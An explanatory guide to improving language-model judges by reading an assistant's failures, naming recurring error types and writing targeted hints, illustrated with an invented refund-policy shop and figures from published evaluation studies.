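# Writing hints for AI judges from manual analysis of a model's errors

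## Language models as judges, and what a hint adds

A language model acts as a judge when people prompt it to grade answers from another model, called the evaluated model. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", and people use it because a model grades faster and more cheaply than a person does. Some judges score answers on a scale, and others rank several answers or write critiques. The simplest kind grades one answer at a time as pass or fail. Yan (2025), in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, recommends pass or fail wherever the criterion is reasonably objective, because both people and models struggle to tell a 3 from a 4.

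Strong language-model judges have matched human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, but agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise, according to the background section of *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) complain that people often ignore this variation and reuse a judge that worked in one study without checking it again for the new use.

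### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's prompt contains at least an instruction, the question and the answer to grade. Most prompts also name a criterion, and some define it. Chehbouni and colleagues list other common additions: a role for the model, a few graded examples, reference material such as a human-written summary, and the output format. The judge returns a verdict, often with a short explanation, and ordinary software extracts the verdict from the text.

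*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) includes a typical general-purpose prompt. Under it, the model acts as an impartial judge, considers "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", and writes a brief thought followed by Yes or No. The prompt has room for extra criteria. Without them, it can conveniently be used unchanged for a sonnet or a refund reply, but it doesn't specify what a good refund reply has to get right.

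In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to pick the better of two answers to 25 questions in their own field, and gave GPT-4 the same choices. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with each other 75% and 72% of the time. The experts' written reasons show that they caught harmful advice and missing information that GPT-4 overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the experts wanted something a patient could understand. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by only four percentage points in each field, which isn't very surprising, since that instruction adds no information about the field.

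Some standards are hard for any model to pick up from general training, even though newer models surely know more dietetics than GPT-4. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, studied judges that IBM already used in production to check programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. The team had carefully tuned these judges with human feedback, but the judges still found only about 45 to 63% of the known errors. The true share may well be lower, because the team counted an error as known only if the judge or a rule-based checker found it. Many of the missed errors were omissions, which a judge can notice only if it knows what should be there, such as a check that a file operation succeeded.

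Evidence also suggests that judges can apply expert standards once somebody writes them down. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote detailed criteria for professional tasks, and two of the three judges tested then agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The tasks differ too much from dietetics or COBOL for a strict comparison, but a fair part of the gap seems to come from judges lacking information rather than ability.

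Experts often can't list their standards in advance. Husain's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a practitioner's guide, gives an example from Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain English into database queries. A user asked for a count "per hour", and the assistant wrote a query covering only one hour of data. Honeycomb's expert failed it because a single hour can't show an hourly pattern; the query needed to cover at least ten hours. A judge with a general prompt could easily pass that query, and the expert might never have thought to mention the rule before seeing a query that broke it.

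### The same prompt with and without a hint

Take an invented shop whose assistant answers customers' questions about refunds. The shop wants a judge to grade the assistant's answers, and starts with this prompt, to which it attaches the refund policy, the question and the answer:

> You are grading an answer that a shop's assistant gave to a customer's question about refunds. Read the shop's policy, the question and the answer. Pass the answer if it is accurate, relevant and helpful. Otherwise fail it. Explain your reason in one or two sentences, then write PASS or FAIL.

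Suppose a customer asks about returning opened headphones. Under the policy, the shop refunds opened items that pass an inspection. The assistant replies that opened headphones qualify and that the money will arrive within a week. The judge passes this reply because it is friendly, relevant and close to the policy. The shop's policy expert fails it because some headphones don't pass the inspection, and those customers come back quoting the promise. The policy document covers what the shop refunds, but not how an assistant should word its replies about refunds.

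The shop can add a paragraph to the prompt:

> The assistant sometimes presents a refund as settled when the policy first requires a check that staff have not yet made. Fail an answer that does this, even if the rest is correct. Do not fail an answer that states the condition ("if the item passes inspection") or one that confirms a refund staff have already approved.

That paragraph is a hint, which is guidance in the judge's prompt about one error type. An error type is a named and defined kind of failure that recurs across answers. The hint describes what the error looks like and what does and doesn't count as an instance. The prompt without hints is the baseline prompt. Fandina and colleagues use the word a little differently. Their "analytic hints" are short messages about the problems a checker found in each program. The refund hint is the same for every answer, and the judge has to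 find the instances itself.

A hint differs from general criteria and reference answers, which people also put into judges' prompts. A general criterion such as "Be accurate" applies to every answer, but it leaves the judge to decide whether a premature promise is inaccurate or merely optimistic. A reference answer is an example of a correct response, as Husain and Shankar define it in *AI Evals*, their FAQ for people who build AI products. It helps with one question (here, the one about headphones), and the shop would need another for the next question, whereas the hint applies to any question where the assistant might promise too much.

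A worked example is a complete answer together with its verdict and the reasoning behind it. Honeycomb's prompt contained several. The judge has to infer which feature of the example mattered, and it may generalise from the wrong one, such as headphones instead of promises. A hint states the feature outright. Hints and examples work well together, and a stated rule alone is not always enough. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) used a judge to find communication skills in job advertisements. The prompt said not to count a mention of mentoring unless the advertisement elaborated on it or gave other signs of communication, but the judge applied this rule inconsistently. The paper suggests that rules people apply by reflex may need explicit examples and counterexamples.

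Fine-tuning differs more from a hint because it changes the judge itself, adjusting the model's internal weights by training it on many graded examples. A hint changes only the prompt, so a policy expert with no technical training can read it, dispute it and delete it the same day. Husain would rather put that effort into the model being evaluated than fine-tune a judge.

### Measuring agreement on the refund answers

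Whether the shop needs hints depends on how much the baseline judge's grades differ from the expert's. In this invented example, the expert grades 100 of the assistant's answers and fails 40. The judge grades the same 100 with the baseline prompt, failing 20 of the 40 bad answers and wrongly failing 6 of the 60 good ones.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fails | 20 | 20 | 40 |
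| Expert passes | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of answers on which judge and human give the same verdict:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{20 + 54}{100} = 74\%$$

The shop wants the judge to agree with its policy on what makes a good answer, and the expert's labels stand in for that policy. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The distinction matters whenever the expert is tired or inconsistent, because the labels may then not match the policy.

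On its own, 74% sounds tolerable. But a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the expert on all 60 good ones and score 60%. If the assistant were better, and the expert failed only 5 answers in 100, the same useless judge would score 95%. So it helps to measure the two kinds of answer separately. Failure recall is the share of the answers people failed that the judge also fails. Pass recall is the share of the answers people passed that the judge also passes:

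$$\text{failure recall} = \frac{20}{40} = 50\% \qquad \text{pass recall} = \frac{54}{60} = 90\%$$

The refund judge rarely fails a good answer, but it passes half of the bad ones. The judge that passes everything has a pass recall of 100% and a failure recall of zero, and real judges can come close to that. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of written feedback. The models identified valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught invalid feedback less than 25% of the time.

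A lenient judge also flatters the evaluated model. The refund judge passes 74 answers, so the shop would report a 74% success rate when the expert's figure is 60%. (That this equals the agreement is a coincidence of the numbers.) Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to remove the bias when the two recalls are known:

$$\frac{0.74 + 0.50 - 1}{0.50 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.24}{0.40} = 60\%$$

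This corrects the average, which is enough for a quarterly report, but it can't identify which 20 of the 74 passed answers are bad. Finding those requires improving the judge.

Cohen's kappa is a single number that corrects agreement for what chance would produce. Imagine a judge that fails 26 answers in 100, as the real one does, but picks them at random. It would join the expert in failing an answer with probability 0.40 × 0.26, and join the expert in passing one with probability 0.60 × 0.74. Adding the two gives the chance agreement:

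$$P_e = 0.40 \times 0.26 + 0.60 \times 0.74 = 0.548$$

Kappa is the distance the judge has covered from there towards perfect agreement. With $P_o$ for the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.74 - 0.548}{1 - 0.548} \approx 0.42$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is what the judge that passes everything scores. Whether 0.42 is good depends on how well people agree on the same task. Yan calls 0.4 to 0.6 substantial and reports often seeing human raters reach only 0.2 to 0.3 with each other. The experts in *PRBench* reached 0.589, and the human raters in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) averaged 0.801.

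Practitioners disagree about whether to use kappa here. *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions that Husain published for checking judges, reserves kappa for comparing two human graders and uses the two recalls for the judge. That seems right for deciding what to fix, because a kappa of 0.42 could come from a lenient judge or a harsh one, and they need opposite fixes. Kappa is still worth reporting, mostly because so many published studies report it.

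Many guides call the two recalls the "true positive rate" and "true negative rate", but they differ on which is which. In *AI Evals*, "positive" means that an error is present, so the true positive rate is failure recall, and the refund judge scores 50%. In *Validate Evaluator*, "positive" means that the answer passes, so the same judge has a true positive rate of 90%. Husain contributed to both. The Python library *judgy* also treats a pass as positive, as do Lee and colleagues, who call pass recall "sensitivity". A target such as "both rates above 90%" means the same under either definition, but a reader who sees only the refund judge's true positive rate of 90% could wrongly conclude that it catches most bad answers.

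### From missed failures to hints

The shop writes hints because the judge passed 20 bad answers. People first read a sample of the assistant's answers, note what is wrong with each, and name the error types that recur. The judge already catches some errors unaided, so they choose which types need a hint and add those hints to the prompt. They then test the new prompt against the baseline, using graded answers that nobody consulted while writing the hints, to see whether failure recall has risen above 50% and how far, if at all, pass recall has fallen from 90%.

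## Reading failures and naming the error types

Practitioners call the work of finding and naming error types "error analysis". At the shop, it starts with the 40 answers out of 100 that the expert marked FAIL. That label doesn't record what went wrong, so the expert rereads the 40 answers and takes notes.

### Drawing the sample and taking notes

The reading sample is the set of answers people read to find error types. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends gathering representative records of real use, or generating synthetic ones if the product has no data yet. The shop drew its 100 answers at random from ordinary conversations. Reading only the conversations that led to a complaint would have been quicker, but it would have overrepresented errors that customers notice, such as getting store credit when they expected cash. It could have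 missed a customer who was wrongly told that the deadline had passed and kept the shoes without complaining.

For each failed answer, the expert writes a short free note, with no list of categories to choose from. Social scientists call this step open coding, where a "code" is a label for a piece of text. One note might read "told her she's too late, but the parcel only came last week". The notes should stay this close to the answer, because a note like "inaccurate" would fit most of the 40 failures and wouldn't help with any of them.

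Husain and Shankar want a domain expert to do this, ideally one person with the final say. They advise beginners to note only the first failure in each record, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. That advice suits an AI agent that works through dozens of steps. A refund reply is one short message, and a wrong deadline doesn't cause a missing fee, so noting every error would take the shop little extra work. The expert in this example follows the advice anyway and records one error per answer.

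### Grouping and counting

Next, the expert sorts the notes into groups, names each group and counts the notes in it. Husain and Shankar call this axial coding and consider it the most important step.

| Error type | A typical note | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline counted from the order date instead of delivery | "told her she's too late, but the parcel only came last week" | 14 |
| Cash promised where the policy gives store credit | "store-credit case, he'll expect money" | 11 |
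| Return fee left out | "all correct, but the fee will be a surprise" | 9 |
| One-off errors | "promised the refund before anyone inspected the headphones" | 6 |

The mistake in the headphones reply is one of those that occurred only once in this sample, and a hint about it would assume that it recurs. The counts also don't show which errors the judge already catches.

The method comes from grounded theory, which Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967 as a way to build theories from interviews and observations instead of testing ideas formed beforehand. *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* (Rieger, 2018) compares its later versions. Axial coding belongs to the version that Strauss developed with Juliet Corbin. In it, the researcher breaks the interviews up into coded lines, sorts the coded lines into categories, and then reconnects the categories by asking under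 what conditions something happens, what people do about it and what follows. AI practitioners have mostly kept the sorting and dropped these questions. This is a slight loss, because asking when the deadline error happens might show, for instance, that the assistant makes it mainly when the customer mentions the order date.

All the versions Rieger compares use constant comparison, in which the researcher keeps checking new data against the existing codes and categories. Suppose the expert finds an answer that gives the right number of days but leaves out when they start. The expert compares it with the deadline group and has to decide whether it belongs there, and that decision becomes part of the type's definition.

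A ready-made list of error types would save the work of naming them by hand, but its categories may be too broad for writing hints. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 7,000 failures, from 83 models on 35 datasets, into 17 categories. The missing return fee would fit their "Missing Required Element", and the deadline and cash errors would probably both fall under "Factual Error". These categories are useful for comparing models across many tasks, but a hint based on one would be about as vague as "Be accurate".

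### How many answers to read

Grounded theorists stop collecting data at saturation, the point where new data no longer add to the categories. In error analysis, this means reading answers until new ones reveal no new error types. In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) repeat an old complaint that researchers usually declare saturation without showing it, and propose a rule that others can check. The researcher counts the themes in the first four to six interviews, then divides the number of new themes in the next two or three by that count, and stops when the result is 5% or less, or zero under a stricter version. For example, if the early interviews gave 20 themes and the next ones add one, the result is 1/20, or 5%, which is low enough to stop under the looser version.

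Others stop after a fixed number of cases that add nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule from Francis and colleagues, who suggested an initial sample of, for example, 10 interviews and then perhaps 3 more without a new theme. Records of AI agents are easier to collect than interviews, so the numbers can be larger. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden flaws in software that AI agents had repaired, ended its coding after two consecutive batches of 50 records without a new code.

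None of these rules gives the chance of having missed something. For a random sample, that chance is easy to work out. If an error type is present in a share $p$ of answers, one answer lacks it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ answers all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of answers with the error | 30 answers read | 100 answers read | 300 answers read |
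|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 45% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 79% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The same formula shows how common a missed error type could plausibly be. A type present in 3% of answers has about a 1 in 20 chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. So a type the expert never saw may still occur in about 3% of all answers. For a service that sends 10,000 answers a month, that would be 300 bad answers of a kind nobody has named. By the same reasoning, 13 interviews could miss a theme that a fifth of people would raise.

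Seeing an error once isn't enough to recognise a type, because it looks like a one-off. The chance of seeing it at least twice is lower:

$$P(\text{at least two}) = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

With 100 answers, the chance is 60% for a type that occurs in 2% of answers and only 26% for one that occurs in 1%. Some of the shop's six one-offs may well be real types that happened to turn up once. (Guest and colleagues mention a tool by Fugard and Potts that uses the same calculation. By that tool, a study needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of finding two instances of a theme that 10% of people hold.) The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical tool, takes the share of one-offs in a sample as the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. Six in 100 gives 6%, so the shop has probably found its big error types but hasn't reached saturation in the strict sense.

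Guest and colleagues object to this sort of arithmetic for interviews, partly because interviewers rarely choose people at random. The objection is weaker here because a shop can draw random answers from its logs. But it applies again if the shop follows Husain and Shankar's current advice to let an AI agent pick a varied initial sample and, after 30 human notes, search the remaining records for likely failures. They suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied records. Such a search should find rare error types sooner, but the shop can then no longer use the counts to estimate how common each type is. A shop that wants both could estimate frequencies from a random sample and use the search only to collect more examples.

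*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly error types turn up, using 3,211 debates in which groups of AI agents reached a wrong answer. Fifty debates were enough to find all the broad categories but only 80.8% of the most specific types. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 debates, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000. One type, sycophancy, occurred in a single debate. Hints depend on specific types, so the percentages for specific types are the relevant ones. Every debate in these samples was a failure, and the shop has only 40 failures. The percentages also slightly overstate coverage, because they leave out any type that never appeared in the 3,211 debates.

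### Standards that change during the reading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people's standards shift as they grade, and named this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover some of those criteria only by grading.

In the study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks for each one. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 had listed up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The prompt told the model not to list hashtags. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and had up to 40 minutes to explore the tool while thinking aloud.

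Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, and later wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and became unsure whether the hashtag rule covered this. Several went back to change earlier grades. One admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades. A participant who had started with the criteria rather than the grading thought the tool should make everyone view "at least 20 examples first".

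Nine volunteers in one short session can't show how common drift is or how many grades it changes. Drift could happen at the shop if the expert passes the first few answers that leave out the return fee, because the customers didn't ask about it, then decides around answer 60 that customers need to know. Unless the expert regrades the early answers, the labels will mix two standards, and a judge that applies the later one throughout will look wrong on those answers. So whenever the expert changes the definition of an error type, they have to regrade earlier borderline answers. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that helps by updating the list of types as a person annotates and checking earlier records for each new pattern.

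Drift doesn't always improve a standard, either. Loosening "all proper nouns" to "most" may make the standard more sensible, or it may just mean accepting what the model produces. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), the people who evaluated chatbot answers grew more familiar with their criteria over two rounds but not necessarily more accurate, and they kept confusing criteria such as correctness and depth. The shop has a written policy, so if the expert wants to relax a standard, somebody can check whether the policy allows it.

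### What a model can take over

One person can read forty failures in an evening, but four thousand would take so long that a language model might have to do the reading. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*. They wrote down the issue in each of 297 flawed outputs from tasks such as translation, maths and question answering. They then gave several models the same cases, along with the correct answers, and asked each model to name the most important issue. Another model compared these explanations with the human ones. Strong models matched the human's issue in about two thirds of cases (66% for GPT-4o and 69% for Qwen-2.5-32B), and the smallest model did so in 31%.

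Some of the misses were errors of logic. In one case, an automatic check failed because it looked for a name in Russian and the output had it in English. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra text in the answer, but extra text wouldn't stop the check from finding a name that was there. Other explanations were too shallow. For an ambiguous question with two defensible answers, GPT-4o reported only that the expected term was missing. A few were arguably not misses, as when the human wrote that the output had hit its length limit and GPT-4o wrote that it was incomplete.

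Grouping the issues was harder. Chirkova and colleagues scored the models' groups on a scale where 1 means the same groups as the human's and 0 means chance. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.13 to 0.17 on real cases, compared with 0.63 to 0.83 on artificial cases with clear-cut issues. A low score means the expert would have grouped the issues differently, but the groups may still be useful, because grouping is partly a matter of taste. The models also tended to invent issues in correct answers, so the researchers showed them only outputs that had already scored badly. The shop therefore needs the expert's pass and fail verdicts before it asks a model to find issues.

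These models are about two years old, and newer ones probably do better. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs open and axial coding in rounds until few new categories appear. With GPT-5-mini, it recovered 73 to 91% of the failure types that experts had found in three collections of agent records. It also found types missing from the experts' lists, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and then not making it. On individual records, its categories covered the expert's explanation 58 to 88% of the time. Lu and colleagues still want people to review the categories and treat them as hypotheses.

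A model may not produce the same error types twice. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a model that analysed failures received identical input twice and returned nine categories the first time and eight the second. Pitre and colleagues used a check that is useful for any machine-made list. They asked annotators to describe failures in their own words before seeing the types, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the specific types.

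The advice in hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) seems about right for a small team. A person writes notes on the first 30 to 50 records, a model proposes groups, and the person corrects them. A model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although they need different fixes. At the shop, it could just as easily merge the deadline and cash errors into "wrong policy information".

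### Defining a type so that others find the same answers

An error type is useful to a judge only if another reader would assign it to the same answers. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that this agreement can fail badly. The study set out to measure "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a maths problem and then drops or misuses it. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected solutions by 12 models in 11 languages, and Collapse came out as the most common failure in every model.

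Native speakers then checked 179 of the solutions. They agreed with the inspector almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93, but barely better than chance on whether a failure was Collapse, with a kappa of 0.09. Beesetty also compared two other models with the inspector and found the same pattern. Across all three comparisons, kappa was 0.85 to 0.93 on correctness and 0.05 to 0.35 on the category.

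The obvious explanation is that the category was too vague for anyone to apply. But other native speakers regraded the failures and agreed with the first group at 0.66, leaving out cases they marked as unclear. The main problem was the inspector's prompt, which differed from the people's instructions in four ways:

- The people's definition covered only parts that the model had noticed, while the inspector's covered parts "noticed or invented".
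- The people had an example, and the inspector had none.
- The people answered one yes-or-no question about solutions they had judged wrong. The inspector had to look for evidence of every category in every solution, which invites finding some.
- Only the inspector's prompt said to judge against the reference answer.

When Beesetty gave the same model the instructions people had received, word for word, its kappa with the second group of speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, close to the agreement between the two groups.

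The experiment can't separate the effects of the four differences, and it covers only one category in school maths. Both groups of people also saw the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. This weakens the experiment as a test of the category itself, but a shared narrow reading is more or less the goal for a team that wants its judge to read a definition the way its expert does.

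Beesetty also found that 50.1% of the failures showed evidence of more than one category. The software gave each failure a single label, from the first category that matched. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common category in 11 of the 12 models, and across all possible orders Collapse made up between 26% and 76% of failures. The refund counts have the same weakness, because the expert recorded one error per answer. If some of the 14 deadline answers also leave out the fee, the 9 under "return fee left out" is an undercount. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) handles overlaps with a fixed priority order, which keeps the labels consistent, but the counts still depend on the order. It's cleaner to check for each error type separately and let an answer have several.

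Some disagreements came from faulty data. The Bengali and Chinese translations of two problems left out that certain puppies had spots, so the reference answers didn't match the problems the models were solving. The inspector labelled 27 of 32 such solutions as Collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to only 4 and 8. The same could happen to the shop if it gave its judge an outdated refund policy.

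For the refund assistant, all this suggests defining each type through a yes-or-no question, a boundary, and an example on either side of it:

> **Deadline from the wrong date.** Does the answer calculate the return deadline, or say it has passed, by counting from the order date? The policy counts from the delivery date. Yes: "You ordered on 1 June, so your return period is over." No: an answer that gives the length of the return period without mentioning when it starts, which is unhelpful but a different error.

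Before involving a judge, the expert can test a definition by asking a colleague to apply it to answers the two haven't discussed. If they disagree, the definition probably needs work. If they agree with each other but not with the judge, the problem is more likely to be the judge or its prompt. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates a similar test with four language models, which label fresh records independently and then discuss them. If their average kappa stays below 0.75, the system merges, adds or relabels types and tries again. That saves time, but models can agree with each other more than with people. In Beesetty's study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.33 with the original inspector and less than 0.10 with either group of native speakers, so the colleague who tests the definition should be a person.

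## Deciding which error types need a hint

The error analysis counted the refund assistant's mistakes, but a hint can correct only the judge's mistakes. A hint may well be worth writing for an error that the assistant makes once in a hundred answers if the judge always misses it, whereas a hint about a daily error that the judge always catches only makes the prompt longer.

### Comparing error types with verdicts

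Each of the 40 bad answers already has an error type. The expert now looks up the baseline judge's verdict on each one and counts again. In the invented example, the result is:

| Error type | Answers | Judge fails | Judge passes | Failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline counted from the order date | 14 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| Cash promised instead of store credit | 11 | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Return fee left out | 9 | 2 | 7 | 22% |
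| One-off errors | 6 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Going by frequency alone, the shop would write hints about the deadline and store credit. But the judge already catches most store-credit errors, perhaps because those answers flatly contradict a sentence in the policy. The missing fee is rarer and accounts for 7 of the 20 misses. So the deadline and the fee get hints, and store credit doesn't. (Fandina and colleagues also based their COBOL hints on errors that experts had seen judges miss.)

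The table counts any FAIL verdict as a catch, even if the judge failed the answer for an unrelated reason. For example, a deadline answer might also leave out the fee, and the judge might have objected only to that. The expert should therefore read the judge's explanations for the 20 catches, which are only a sentence or two each.

The explanations can also show that the judge noticed an error but the verdict didn't reflect it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its judge scored intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 125 of 220 test conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check didn't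 use the judge's scores, and it failed none of the 220 conversations. A hint about cart errors would have done little, because the judge was already finding them. The team needed a category for these errors and a pass/fail check that used it.

People have to identify the error types in the table, because a judge can't list errors it misses. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of nutrition advice in Indonesian, a judge sorted errors into a fixed set of categories. Three human raters wrote free notes without seeing those categories. On 6 of 50 items, they objected that the answer broke the standard format for a nutrition diagnosis, often by reading the "S" for "sign/symptom" as *solusi*, or "solution". The judge's categories didn't include this error, so a table built from them would have left it out.

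### Errors that judges tend to miss

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) is an early study with this kind of table. Its judges marked trivia answers as correct or incorrect using reference answers. The researchers hand-coded the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model and measured how often two of the best judges at the time caught each type of error.

| Error type | Share | GPT-4 Turbo recall | Llama-3 70B recall |
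|---|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 86.9% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Under-specified | 37.3% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Too many items | 2.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few items | 2.47% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Other | 1.23% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs. An answer with "Edward" instead of "Edward VI" was under-specified, and the judges usually accepted such answers. Multiplying each error type's share by GPT-4 Turbo's miss rate shows that it missed about 17 times as many under-specified answers as wrong names, although wrong names were more than twice as common. The shares add up to about 131%, presumably because one answer could have several errors. The recalls in the bottom row are probably based on only a handful of answers, so they are unreliable.

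Newer judges still miss some types of error more than others. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers from four countries marked cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written by language models. The six best judges, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 36 to 72% of the linguistic errors but only 19 to 31% of the places where essential cultural context was missing. Part of that gap may come from the task, because judges had to highlight each error and missing context is hard to highlight. But missing context also had the lowest recall when judges only had to decide whether a given sentence contained an error.

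In other studies, researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly what was missing. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes of medical consultations. They then tested whether a judge that read the transcript scored the flawed note below the intact one, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that reviewed answer keys caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10 to 15% of the correct entries that researchers had deleted.

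This may be why the refund judge does so badly on the missing fee. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, and asking their judges about completeness didn't make detection usable. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the two methods that did this caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it flagged 6.2% of the intact ones. The shop has an easier problem because it knows which fact tends to be missing, so it can write a hint that names the fee. That is some reason to expect the hint to work better than a general request for completeness, but Fox and colleagues didn't test a hint about a single known omission.

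A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which errors it misses. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges pick the better of two answers, one of which contained a planted error. On a hard subset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, at 76.3%, but chose correctly in only 36.7% of the pairs where the error was an omission. GPT-4o-mini had the worst overall accuracy, at 51.1%, and scored 51.7% on omissions, about the same as a coin flip. There were only 30 omission pairs, but the results suggest that the shop should redo its table whenever it changes the model behind the judge.

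### Good answers that the judge fails

The table leaves out the 60 good answers, of which the judge wrongly failed 6. The expert also reads these six and the judge's explanations for them, looking for a shared cause. Suppose the judge failed several as unhelpful because they gave a condition ("we'll refund you once the item passes inspection") when the customer wanted a plain yes. The shop could then write a hint telling the judge not to fail an answer for stating a condition that is in the policy. If the six have nothing in common, the expert has no pattern to describe in a hint.

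Which hints are needed depends on the judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the best judges' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. The rest included rejecting correct maths solutions, some of which used uncommon notation or an unusual method. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found the opposite tendency when judges assigned specific error labels, with most labels used more readily than by human experts. A judge like that might need more hints about acceptable answers than about errors.

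### Remedies other than a hint

A high miss rate shows that the judge needs help with an error type, but the help doesn't have to be a hint. The expert should reread the missed answers and work out why the judge passed them.

The shop could also try to prevent the error by changing the assistant's prompt, which would give customers correct answers in a way that no change to the judge can. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) recommends reserving automated evaluators for failures that persist after a team has fixed its prompts, because many teams discover that they never told the model what they wanted. In this example, the prompt already says that the return period starts at delivery, and the assistant sometimes gets it wrong anyway. If the prompt didn't include that rule, adding it might remove most of the 14 deadline errors. The shop would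 then have to collect new answers and count the errors again, since the old table would describe an assistant it no longer uses.

Ordinary code is better than a judge when an objective rule can identify the error, such as a wrong format, an empty field or an impossible date. A code check may need only a few labelled examples, whereas *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 per error type for a judge. The assistant writes free text, so a reply such as "I'm afraid you're too late" contains no date for code to compare with the delivery date. Code could make that comparison if the assistant filled in a "return by" field. Similarly, a search for the word "fee" would also accept "there is no fee".

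Sometimes the judge misses an error because people haven't settled what counts as one. *AI Evals* treats hesitation over whether an answer should pass as a sign that the definition needs work. If the expert is still unsure whether a reply must mention the fee when the customer didn't ask about it, whoever owns the policy should decide that before anyone writes a hint. Otherwise the hint would commit the judge to an answer nobody has chosen.

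The judge may also lack the evidence. If a customer's message doesn't say when the parcel arrived, and only the shop's order record has that date, describing the deadline error won't help the judge work out the right deadline. The remedy is to put the record in the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge with and without source documents on 1,100 claims that people had already checked. The judge wrongly rejected 43% of supported claims without the source and 15% with it. A more capable judge didn't make up for a missing source. However, the source helped only a little for dialogues and long summaries.

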